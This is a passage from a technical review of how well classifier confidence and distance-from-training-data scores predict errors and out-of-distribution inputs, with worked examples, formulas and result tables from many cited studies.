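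*Hybrid uncertainty quantification for selective text classification in ambiguous tasks* (2023) introduced a method that uses confidence for texts near the training data and combines the confidence and distance rankings for texts farther away. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that it did best on ambiguous tasks. The 2025 study adds a second version, whose results are in the hybrid column of the medical results table.

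On mortality, the hybrid of confidence and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for confidence alone and 0.37 for distance alone. If the confidence figure is right, distance adds information there, even though it is no better than confidence on its own. On outpatient visits, this hybrid scored 0.40, the same as confidence, so adding Mahalanobis distance had no visible benefit. The original hybrid, which used robust density estimation instead, scored 0.47, and withholding the 40% of visits it ranked as least certain raised the classifier's accuracy by 15%. Robust density estimation scored only 0.17 alone on this task, so a distance that is weak by itself can still improve on confidence when the two are combined.

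The hybrids were less useful on the small data sets. On the picture descriptions, the second hybrid scored −0.16, compared with 0.11 for distance alone, because it included confidence, which ranked the predictions in the wrong order. A small validation set can't reliably show which part of a hybrid should get more weight.

Khallaf and Sharoff also tested the original hybrid. In English, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.70 for confidence. In Arabic, it was 0.67, the same as Mahalanobis distance. These gains are much smaller than the variation between the test parts.

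Another sign of an unreliable prediction, which doesn't use distance, is how much the probabilities vary when the classifier is run 20 times with random units switched off. This variation scored 0.49 on mortality, slightly more than the best hybrid, but only 0.28 on outpatient visits. Averaging the 20 sets of probabilities and using the highest average as the confidence scored 0.44 on outpatient visits, better than ordinary confidence but worse than the hybrid with robust density estimation. The main drawback of both methods is that the classifier has to run 20 times for each text.

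### New languages and sources

Distance from the training data should be most useful when the new texts differ from that data. Khallaf and Sharoff tested this by applying their sentence classifier to two other collections. The first paired Wikipedia articles, which they treated as complex, with articles from Vikidia, a similar encyclopedia for children. It included English and French, which were in the training data, and Catalan, Italian and Spanish, which were not. The second contained Spanish news sentences and manually simplified versions of them. F1 fell from an average of 0.83 on the original data to 0.68 on the encyclopedia texts and 0.67 on the news texts.

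The table shows how many percentage points F1 changed when the classifier withheld 15% of its predictions. "Averaged confidence" means the highest class probability after averaging 20 runs with random units switched off.

| Test texts | Confidence | Averaged confidence | Mahalanobis | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopedia | −0.13 | 2.61 | 1.04 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
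| English encyclopedia | 2.56 | 4.64 | 1.05 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| French encyclopedia | 2.15 | 2.85 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Spanish encyclopedia | 2.64 | 2.98 | 2.45 | 2.08 | 2.48 |
| Spanish news | −0.16 | 2.78 | −3.13 | −0.32 | −2.78 |

Mahalanobis distance improved F1 less than ordinary confidence did on every set except the Catalan one, and it lowered F1 on the Spanish news. The isolation forest had ranked errors best in Arabic and English on the original data, but it lowered F1 on three of the five new sets. A distance that detects errors well on texts from the training source may therefore not work on texts from another source. Ordinary confidence also slightly lowered F1 on the Catalan texts and the Spanish news. Averaged confidence was the only score in the table that improved F1 on every set.

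The Spanish news set provides weak evidence. It contains only 334 sentences, and the standard deviation of the change across the five trained models was 8 points for Mahalanobis distance and 6 points for averaged confidence. The English encyclopedia set has more than 57,000 texts, so its results are much more stable.

On the English set, the scores rank in the same order by the share of withheld predictions that were wrong. Among the 15% of predictions that each score withheld, 53% were wrong for averaged confidence, 44% for ordinary confidence, 37% for Mahalanobis distance and 28% for the local outlier factor. The classifier's results imply that it was wrong on about 27% of all the English texts, so the local outlier factor was no better than withholding predictions at random. Mahalanobis distance helped to find errors, but both confidence scores found more.

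In one place, the paper misdescribes these shares by reporting that withholding the most uncertain 1% of the original data captured 58% of the errors on average. The classifier was wrong on about 18% of those texts, so withholding 1% of them could remove at most about one error in 18. The 58% must be the share of withheld predictions that were wrong.

Khallaf and Sharoff also favour different methods in different parts of the paper. In the abstract, they favour those that run the classifier repeatedly. In the results section, they describe Mahalanobis distance as "the most reliable and consistent choice". In the conclusions, they recommend confidence and entropy when training data is plentiful and the new texts resemble it, and repeated runs when the language or source changes.

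These statements rest partly on different measures. The researchers evaluated every score in nine ways. Some measure how well the score ranks errors, some how well it matches the true probability of an error, and some how much withholding predictions helps. The measures often gave conflicting results. In English, for example, AUROC had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with F1 on the most trusted predictions, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the methods identically. A claim that distance is the best score for a classifier therefore needs to specify the measure and whether the test texts came from the same source as the training data.

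## Why near items are misclassified and far items are not

In the studies of text classifiers, distance from the training data sometimes predicted errors fairly well and sometimes no better than chance. This is largely because a classifier's label depends on where a text lies along a few directions in the representation, whereas distance counts every direction.

### The direction that decides the label

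A classifier with two classes predicts "positive" when δ · v + b is above zero. Here v is the text's representation, δ is the difference between the weights of the two classes, and b is a constant. We can split any representation into three parts,

v = c + a u + r,

where c is the training centroid, u is the vector of length 1 that points the same way as δ, a is the text's position along u, and r is whatever remains, at right angles to u. Then

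score = (δ · c + b) + |δ| a, and squared distance from the centroid = a² + |r|².

The label depends only on a, but the distance depends on both a and r. Like the second number in the toy classifier, r can put a text far from the training data without affecting its label.

The table applies this to an invented film-review classifier. Its training centroid lies on the boundary between the classes, and the class centroids lie at a = 3 and a = −3, both with r = 0.

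| Text | a | Length of r | Distance to training centroid | Distance to nearest class centroid | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A superb film." | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | Positive, correct |
| "Superb acting, but the script ruins it." | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Positive, wrong |
| "Superb, if you need help falling asleep." | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | Positive, wrong |
| "A superb kettle." | 3 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.0 | Positive, correct |
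| "This kettle trips the fuse." | 0.2 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | Positive, wrong |

Only the complaint about the fuse fits the hypothesis, since it is both far from the training data and wrongly labelled. The review that praises the acting and condemns the script is the nearest of the five to the training centroid. Measuring distance from the nearest class centroid instead corrects that, as in the earlier two-axis example. It doesn't help with the sarcastic review, which has the same distances as "A superb film", or with the text about the superb kettle, which is far from both classes but correctly labelled.

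### Errors close to the training data

In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) studied reviews that several strong classifiers all got wrong, to find out what makes a text hard to classify. They fine-tuned BERT on Amazon product reviews and two sets of film reviews, PangMovie and VaderMovie, then gave its representations to four other classifiers: nearest neighbours, a random forest, a support vector machine and logistic regression. The five classifiers' F1 scores on each data set were within half a percentage point of one another, at about 94% for Amazon, 87% for PangMovie and 89% for VaderMovie. All five misclassified the same 216 Amazon reviews, 120 PangMovie reviews and 85 VaderMovie reviews.

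The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a text the most common label among the closest training texts, so it failed on these reviews because the training reviews around them mostly had the other label. An F1 of 94% implies about 2,000 errors in each fifth of the 168,000 Amazon reviews, so the 216 hardest errors are extreme cases and may have different causes from ordinary ones.

Eight people, half from computer science and half from linguistics, judged 60 of the hard reviews from each data set. Four of them read each review and decided whether the model or the data set's label was wrong, and why. They reached a consensus on which was wrong for at least 87% of the reviews in every data set.

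| Data set | Model at fault | Label at fault | No consensus or "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| PangMovie | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| VaderMovie | Almost 80% | 7% | 15% |

**Ambiguous texts.** The most common cause on Amazon was ambivalence, where a review contains both praise and criticism and neither dominates. One example is "Expensive but won't oxidize metal. Maybe better than soap". Ambivalence accounted for 30% of the Amazon sample according to the paper's results section, but 40% according to its introduction. It was also a major cause in PangMovie. Opposing cues tend to cancel out, which leaves the representation between the classes, where a is close to zero. Such a text can be very close to the training centroid, but the classifier's confidence in its label is low, so confidence can flag it when distance doesn't.

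De Andrade and colleagues also plotted the representations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together. Many of the hard reviews, but not all, lay on the borders between the classes. This is weak evidence about distance, because t-SNE does not preserve the distances between points that are far apart, and the researchers did not measure how far the reviews were from a centroid.

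Near items can be counted as misclassified because their labels are wrong or disputed. The Amazon labels come from star ratings, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. The review "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months" had a positive label, so a classifier that correctly calls it negative is marked wrong. The text need not be unusual, so its distance from the training data should be similar to that of other negative reviews.

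Label errors make a distance measure seem worse than it is. Suppose a share s of the recorded errors are really correct predictions on mislabelled texts, with the same distances as other correct predictions. If distance ranks the real errors with an AUROC of A, the measured value is

(1 − s) × A + s × 0.5.

If the label is at fault in one third of the errors (s = 1/3), as in the Amazon sample, an AUROC of 0.70 would appear as 0.63, and a perfect measure would score only 0.83. The share is probably lower among ordinary errors, because the study deliberately selected reviews whose labels all the classifiers contradicted. Of the 20 Amazon reviews where the judges blamed the label, they gave an incorrect label as the reason for 13 and chose other explanations for the other 7.

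Errors in the training data also affect the centroids and the covariance matrix. Guérin and colleagues argue that if the classifier gets an image wrong even in training, the network probably represents that image differently from the rest of its class. They found that a detector caught errors better when it was fitted without such images.

**Misleading cues.** In about a quarter of the Amazon and PangMovie samples, and 37% of the VaderMovie sample, the judges thought the text had enough cues to be labeled correctly. The model had failed on these reviews for some reason other than sarcasm or ambivalence. A second round of judging sorted the 52 reviews by linguistic cause.

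| Data set | Reviews | Leading causes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14 | Comparisons and contrasts, more than half |
| PangMovie | 16 | Idioms and newly coined words, 38% |
| VaderMovie | 22 | Knowledge of people, films or events, one third |

One product review reads "Can't turn off the unit the fast charger work perfect". "Can't" is common in complaints, so the classifier may mislabel this review by relying on a cue that works for most training reviews. The percentages come from only a handful of texts, but the leading causes seem to differ between kinds of review.

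Sarcasm can have the same effect. It accounted for more than 23% of the hard film reviews but almost none of the Amazon ones. If a sarcastic review uses the words of sincere praise, the classifier may place it deep among positive reviews, with a small distance and high confidence, so neither score would reveal the error. Finding it would require other information, such as the output of a separate sarcasm detector, which de Andrade and colleagues suggest adding.

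### Correct predictions far from the training data

"A superb kettle" is an example of background shift. The unfamiliar subject increases r, but "superb", the decisive cue, keeps a at 3. This is probably why the classifier trained on film-review sentences was as accurate on Yelp reviews as on its own test data, even though the two sources were easy to tell apart.

Cues don't always carry over to a new subject. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but a compliment about mascara. Distance from the training data can show that a text is on a new subject, but not whether the cues still have their old meaning there.

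*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) argues against rejecting shifted images that a classifier can still label reliably. It adds that standard tests penalise a detector for flagging misclassified images from the classifier's own test set, even though a user would want them flagged. A distance that detects errors well can therefore score badly on a test of out-of-distribution detection.

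### Unseen words and confident errors

A text can also be unfamiliar in ways that its vector does not capture. A TF-IDF classifier ignores words that were not in its training texts. In logistic regression, the score is a constant plus the weighted sum of the remaining word values. If no word with a substantial weight remains, the score is close to the constant. With a constant of −2, for example, the probability of "spam" is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 0.12, so the classifier labels the message "legitimate" with confidence 0.88. That confidence comes almost entirely from the constant, because the remaining words provide almost no evidence either way.

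Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* that word-count filters that screen requests to AI systems confidently labeled 72% of the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources "benign". Distance computed from the same word counts may miss such texts too, because a text's vector can point in an ordinary direction even if only a few common words in it appear in the training vocabulary. The share of a text's words that are missing from the training vocabulary is a simple extra check.

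### Confusable classes or unusual features

Two studies of image classifiers give different explanations for the errors. In one, the classifier can't tell certain classes apart. In the other, the misclassified images have unusual features.

Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, studied a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They stored the network's representations of all 1.2 million training images and looked up the nearest ones to each test image. Consistent with the group form of the hypothesis, misclassified images were on average farther from their neighbours than correctly classified ones. More of their neighbours also had a label that differed from the prediction.

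They then tested several scores on the standard test images, a newly collected test set and a set of distorted images. They also tested how well the scores separated correctly classified images from images of unknown classes. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Test images | Confidence | Average distance to neighbours | Neighbours' agreement with the label | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
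| Standard | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.818 | 0.786 |
| Newly collected | 0.826 | 0.781 | 0.815 | 0.798 |
| Distorted | 0.848 | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.842 |
| Unknown classes | 0.818 | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.835 |

On the standard images, counting the neighbours that had the predicted label found errors better than measuring how far away the neighbours were. Ramalho and Miranda suggest, without testing it directly, that the misclassified images may still have been close to the training data, and that the network failed because it could not distinguish the classes there. Confidence did clearly better than distance on the standard images, but its advantage was smaller on the distorted images and almost disappeared on the unknown classes, which were least like the training data.

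The two kinds of information were also complementary. A small neural network given the neighbours' representations, whether each neighbour had the predicted label, and the classifier's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.862 on the standard images, compared with 0.844 for confidence alone.

In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) attribute errors to unusual features. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and fitted a mixture of 100 Gaussian distributions to the networks' representations of the training images, without using the class labels. The mixture gives each test image a probability, which is low if few training images have similar representations. Misclassified images had lower probabilities than correctly classified ones (Mann-Whitney test, p = 0.0000000000002).

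For comparison, the researchers fitted a model to the images' pixels instead of their representations. The probabilities for misclassified and correctly classified images then looked almost identical, although the difference was still significant (p = 0.00009). An image's features can therefore be unusual for the classifier even if its pixels are ordinary. On a network with 80% accuracy, the mixture detected errors about as well as calibrated confidence, which is confidence adjusted to match the actual error rate. It did worse on a network with 73% accuracy. The researchers think this is because the less accurate network was not overconfident, so its confidence was already informative.

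Shao and colleagues conclude that the features of misclassified inputs consistently lie outside the training distribution. Their evidence is a difference between two groups, which allows for many exceptions, so it supports only the weaker claim that these features tend to be less probable.

The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. A mixture of bell curves gives a low probability to the gap between two clusters of training items, so an item in that gap has unusual features and is also hard to assign to either class. The explanations lead to different predictions when the classes overlap so much that training items fill the gap. An ambiguous item there is close to its neighbours even though their labels conflict.

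The first explanation should fit best when the test texts come from the training source, the training set is large and the classes overlap. The outpatient diagnoses meet these conditions, with 363 categories and nine million records, and there confidence was useful for predicting errors while distance did slightly worse than random. The second explanation should fit when training texts are scarce, the classes are well separated, or the test set includes new kinds of text. It seems to fit the drop in accuracy from near to far program code, although part of that drop came from mixing several sources.

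A researcher can check which explanation fits a classifier by finding the training texts nearest to each misclassified item. Close neighbours with conflicting labels suggest confusable classes, and distant neighbours suggest unusual features. If the neighbours are close and share a label that differs from the test label, a misleading cue or a wrong test label is more likely.

### Unusual features and unusual inputs

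*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally against using a trained classifier to detect out-of-distribution inputs. This matters for errors too, because any input from a new class will get a wrong label.

Distance in a classifier's hidden layer measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, not whether the input came from another source. It identifies inputs from other sources only if the features encode how those inputs differ from the training data.

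Training rewards features that separate the known classes, so a classifier that only has to tell cars from trucks doesn't need the features that would set a dog apart from both. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. The representations of the dogs almost completely overlapped with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

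*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this step for training data that all come from one domain, such as X-rays. If the features that identify the domain are statistically independent of those that identify the class, a representation that keeps only what is needed to predict the labels contains no information about the domain. Knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to choose its class, because every training image is an X-ray.

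Real training discards only part of the information about an input's domain, but the effect can still be large. With a classifier trained on medical images, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits. A pretrained network without fine-tuning had the opposite weakness. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images from new classes within the training domain. Yang and colleagues therefore use the pretrained network to check the domain and the trained classifier's features to check the class. These results are for images, but a classifier trained only on film reviews may also discard the information that its texts are about films, because it doesn't help separate the classes.

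*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes an earlier form of this idea, the familiarity hypothesis of Dietterich and Guyer. The hypothesis is that classifiers recognise unknown images mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. By this account, a classifier will treat a text from outside the training distribution as ordinary if the text contains many familiar features.

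Li and colleagues also argue that a representation may contain features that distinguish foreign inputs, but mixed with many irrelevant ones, and distance does not separate the two kinds. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they used the foreign images themselves to choose the 32 to 256 directions that worked best, then recomputed Mahalanobis distance in those directions alone. Its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one foreign data set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what the foreign inputs will be.

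Confidence has a similar problem, because it measures uncertainty about which known label to choose. Photographs that show objects from several known classes get low confidence even though they are in-distribution. Confidence-based scores separated them from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about an out-of-distribution input.

Li and colleagues tested this on text with BART, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the Multi-NLI pairs also accepted 96% of pairs from SNLI, a data set based on image captions, and 83% of pairs from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles. A random score would accept 95% of each. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART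 may have labelled many of its pairs correctly, and rejecting those would have been a mistake. The test covered only confidence-type scores, so it doesn't show how well distance would have worked on these texts.

The paper examines several remedies and finds each of them incomplete:

- **Adding distance to confidence** improved detection on some foreign image sets but gave no clear advantage on others.
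- **Training on examples of foreign images** improved detection in most cases, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on images whose appearance had shifted but whose classes were familiar.
- **Adding an "other" class** worked only when the foreign training examples resembled the foreign test examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples, a network that had learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
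- **Using larger networks and more training data** helped slowly. Even a very large network left an error of over 5% on ImageNet's hardest foreign set for a detector that had seen labelled examples of both kinds of image.

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should handle shifted inputs or flag them. Designers often build networks to ignore changes such as noise or position, so it is inconsistent to expect the same networks to signal those changes. The same conflict arises in text when a film-review classifier receives a review of a superb kettle. If the classifier's last layer ignores the subject, it places the review near positive film reviews and labels it correctly, but the review's distance from the training data no longer shows that it is not about a film.

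### How often the problem arises

Distance can fail for this reason, but how much it fails depends on the data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested this by training RoBERTa on messages from online discussion groups with one topic, Macintosh hardware, left out. Mahalanobis distance separated the new topic from the known ones with an AUROC of 0.51, and nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.57. A linear classifier trained on the same representations, with labelled examples of both new and known topics, reached 0.91. RoBERTa's features therefore contained most of the information needed to recognise the new topic, but a distance fitted only to the known topics did not capture it.

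Detection was much better when the new texts were less similar to the training data. For a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.93 on discussion-group messages and 0.94 on news stories. In most of Balachandran's tests on similar but unseen classes, the best score that needed no examples from outside the training classes was within 0.10 of a linear classifier that had them. The largest gap, about 0.3, was for the Macintosh topic. Balachandran regards these findings as complementary to the argument by Li and colleagues. They support its logic but suggest that severe failures are less common than its examples imply.

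Some failures also come from how researchers build the test. In one experiment on scanned documents, Balachandran found that the supposedly foreign class, memos, had been part of the training data, so Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.56 on it. After the memos were removed and the model retrained, the score rose to 0.94. Anyone who tests distance by holding out a class should therefore remove it before training the classifier and computing the centroids.

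## Distance as a measure of shift between data sets

Researchers also use distance to compare whole data sets, either to detect texts from another source (out-of-distribution, or OOD, detection) or to predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose on new data before anyone has labelled it. Distance often works well for OOD detection. It predicts lost accuracy less reliably, because a shift affects accuracy only if it changes the proportion of texts that the classifier gets wrong.

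### Recognising texts from another source

In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to the last layer of fine-tuned transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and RoBERTa. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, describe those results as the best until then and ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four data sets: IMDB film reviews, SST-2 film-review sentences, discussion-group messages sorted by topic, and questions sorted by type. The foreign texts came from the other data sets in this group and from four more, such as sentences collected for translation. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random starting points and at several stages of training. These are the averages over 1,440 combinations:

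| Score | AUROC | Native texts flagged when 95% of foreign texts are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.897 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.938 | 19.8% |
| TRUSTED | 0.970 | 15.4% |

TRUSTED, the researchers' own score, averages a text's vectors from all the hidden layers, then measures how central the result is among the training texts of the predicted class. For each of many random directions, it calculates the share of those training texts on each side of the new text and keeps the smaller share. A split of 480 to 520 contributes 0.48, while a split of 10 to 990 contributes 0.01. The score is the average of these shares, so it is close to zero for a text at the edge of its class. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't need a covariance matrix or assume that the vectors follow a bell curve.

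The choice of layer mattered as much as the choice of formula. Averaging the layers helped TRUSTED but lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.938 to 0.812. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the averaged vectors don't follow a bell curve.

Results also varied widely between classifiers, which the averages don't show. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.990 for the question classifier but 0.863 for the SST-2 classifier. On RoBERTa, it did about the same as confidence (0.917 against 0.914). Training a classifier for longer usually made texts from other data sets harder to detect, even though its error on held-out texts from its own data set did not rise.

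A high score doesn't always mean that flagging foreign texts is useful, because any two data sets can count as native and foreign in the benchmark. For example, SST-2 sentences are foreign to an IMDB classifier, although both data sets contain film reviews with the same two labels.

### Texts with the same average

Mean pooling can erase the difference between a native text and a foreign one. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens each. In a native text, the token vectors are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In a foreign text, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both texts average to about (0, 0), so any distance computed from the averages is about the same for both.

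AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted ones. It learns several directions from the training texts. For a direction w, a token with vector z gets the weight

exp(β w · z) / Σ exp(β w · z),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the text and β controls how strongly the weights favour the best-matching tokens. The score compares the text's weighted average along w with that of the training texts, and adds up the squared differences over all directions.

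With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, w · z is 2 and −2 for the two native tokens, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and their weighted average along w is 1.93. For both foreign tokens, w · z is 0, so their weighted average is 0. The squared difference from the training texts is about 3.7 for the foreign text and 0 for the native one.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises texts instead of classifying them. The model was trained on BBC news articles. The table gives the AUROCs for recognising foreign inputs.

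| Foreign texts | Mahalanobis, mean pooling | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.690 | 0.975 |
| News from many publishers | 0.864 | 0.985 |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Mahalanobis distance recognised posts and dialogues almost perfectly but had trouble with news from other publishers, which most resembles the training data. A change of publisher can still cause failures. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with only a notice that all images are copyrighted.

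AP-OOD did much worse on English-to-French translation. A threshold that accepted 95% of native texts also accepted 70% of foreign ones, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

Text classifiers can have the same problem. A classifier that bases its label on the mean-pooled vector must give two texts with the same average the same label, however much the texts differ. A distance computed from that average can't detect the problem, but one computed from the individual token vectors might.

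### Background and word order

Baran and colleagues compared eight detection methods on RoBERTa classifiers. Only one, the distance to the nearest training texts, was purely a distance, and none used a centroid or Mahalanobis distance. On new topics in discussion groups, nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs of 0.953 to 0.976, while confidence had AUROCs of 0.898 to 0.957.

They then tested background shift between the film reviews of IMDB and SST-2 and the reviews from Yelp.

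| Training source | Foreign source | Confidence | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.853 | 0.978 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.760 | 0.975 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.757 | 0.878 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.795 | 0.847 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.916 | 0.985 |

Baran and colleagues found background shift particularly hard for most methods. Three methods that beat confidence on new topics did not beat it under background shift. Nearest-neighbour distance beat confidence in every row, though it was clearly weaker in three of them. Low scores for confidence do not necessarily indicate a fault, since the classifier may label many of the foreign reviews correctly.

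Scrambled text was even harder to detect. Baran and colleagues pooled all the words from the headlines on each topic and drew nonsense "headlines" from them at random, matching the originals in word count. When the scrambled headlines came from the training topics, nearest-neighbour distance distinguished them from real headlines with an AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.590 for confidence and 0.506 for the worst method, which is close to guessing.

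The researchers conclude that pretrained language models still behave partly like word counts when they classify texts. A random mixture of words from political headlines still looks like politics. The problem is worse under TF-IDF, since rearranging the words within a text doesn't change its vector. So a text may be close to the training data because its vocabulary is familiar, even when the text means nothing.

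### Foreign texts that lie closer than native ones

Distance from a word-count centroid can even be smaller for texts from a foreign source than for held-out texts from the training source. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) represented texts as TF-IDF vectors scaled to length 1 and measured the cosine between each text and the average training vector. They used 500 held-out texts from each training source and 500 texts from each foreign source.

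For most pairs of data sets, texts from the other data set were much less similar to the training average than held-out texts from the training source were. But IMDB film reviews could be closer to the average of AG-News, a set of short news texts, than AG-News's own held-out texts were. With SST-2 as the training source, AG-News texts were indistinguishable from held-out SST-2 texts by this measure.

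The geometry of centroids shows how this can happen. Let c_A be the training centroid, c_B the average of the foreign vectors, and θ the angle between them. When all vectors have length 1, the training texts' average distance from their own centroid is 1 − |c_A|. The average cosine between a foreign text and the training centroid is

(c_B · c_A) / |c_A| = |c_B| cos θ,

so the foreign texts' average distance is 1 − |c_B| cos θ. They lie closer than the training texts whenever |c_B| cos θ is greater than |c_A|. For example, if |c_A| is 0.4, |c_B| is 0.7 and cos θ is 0.8, the average distance is 0.60 for training texts and 0.44 for foreign ones. A foreign set can therefore seem closer than the training set itself if its texts resemble one another strongly and share enough vocabulary with the training texts.

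Text length may explain the result for film reviews. A long text contains many common words in roughly their usual proportions, so long texts tend to have similar vectors. IMDB reviews average 231 words, and SST-2 sentences about 10. The difference in length would also help explain why SST-2 sentences were far from the IMDB average even though both are film reviews. Chiang and Lee did not test the effect of length, but anyone who uses a word-count centroid can check it by comparing texts of similar length.

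Chiang and Lee also computed a score based on Mahalanobis distance in each of the 12 hidden layers of fine-tuned classifiers. In the early layers of a classifier of IMDB reviews, the score easily distinguished texts from all three other data sets. In deeper layers, SST-2 sentences and Yelp reviews became more similar to IMDB reviews, while AG-News texts stayed far away. The classifier's labels, positive and negative, apply to SST-2 and Yelp but not to news. Early layers may therefore be better for identifying where a text comes from, and late layers for determining whether the classifier's labels apply to it.

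### Why shifts of the same size have different effects

Predicting lost accuracy is harder than recognising a foreign source, because it requires knowing where the classifier makes its mistakes. Divide all possible texts into regions. Let p_r be the share of texts from the training source that fall in region r, q_r the share of new texts that do, and e_r the classifier's error rate in that region. If the error rate within each region stays the same, the overall error rate is Σ p_r e_r before the shift and Σ q_r e_r after it, so

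change in error = Σ_r (q_r − p_r) e_r.

Each region contributes the change in its share of texts, multiplied by its error rate. If the error rate within a region also changes from e_r to f_r, for instance because the labelling rule changes, the sum gains the term Σ q_r (f_r − e_r).

Suppose region A holds 10% of the texts and the classifier mislabels half of them. Regions B and C hold 45% each, with error rates of 5%. The overall error rate is

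0.10 × 50% + 0.45 × 5% + 0.45 × 5% = 9.5%.

If 10 percentage points of the texts move from one region to another, the total variation distance is 0.1 whichever two regions are involved, because it is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. To compare cosine distances as well, we assume the texts of the three regions lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

| Shift | Error rate | Cosine distance between old and new centroids | Average distance of texts from the training centroid |
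|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 0 | 0.356 |
| From B to A | 14.0% | 0.024 | 0.410 |
| From A to B | 5.0% | 0.017 | 0.301 |
| From B to C | 9.5% | 0.023 | 0.356 |

The distance between the old and new centroids is almost the same for the shift that adds 4.5 points of error and the shift that adds none. It also can't show an improvement, because a distance is never negative.

The average distance of the texts from the training centroid follows the error rate here only because the region with the most errors is also rare, and therefore far from the centroid. If the classifier instead mislabelled half the texts in region C and 5% of those in A and B, moving 10 percentage points of the texts from B to C would add 4.5 points of error and leave the average distance unchanged. The change in average distance is Σ (q_r − p_r) d_r, where d_r is the distance of region r. It is proportional to the change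 in error for every possible shift only if the regions' distances and error rates lie on a straight line. Average distance can predict accuracy well when distance also predicts errors on individual texts, but it has the same failures as distance does for individual texts.

In the program-code study, for example, the classifier did better on one group of shifted functions than on another group that was closer to the training data.

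### False alarms on harmless shifts

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, state the same principle formally. They divide the inputs into just two regions, those that a model gets wrong, M, and those it gets right. The error rate is 100% in M and 0% outside it, so the sum reduces to

change in error = Q(M) − P(M),

the share of new inputs that fall in M minus the share of original inputs that did. Moving inputs around outside M has no effect on accuracy, but any method that looks only at the inputs' representations may still register a shift. The researchers conclude that no such method can match its alarms perfectly to the harm.

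They tested this on prior-fitted networks (PFNs), pretrained models that take a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Twelve of the 14 data sets contained tables or images. The other two contained text (online comments and Amazon reviews), which a pretrained encoder turned into vectors. They ran each method on batches of 128 unlabelled items, and it raised an alarm if the batch looked shifted. The alarm threshold was meant to give false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points.

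The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar items are within each data set with how similar items in one set are to items in the other.

| Method | Census incomes, accuracy up 9.4 points | Amazon reviews, down 1.5 points | Online comments, down 7.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 29% | 32% |
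| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| MMD | 100% | 34% | 91% |
| CALD | 0% | 8% | 100% |

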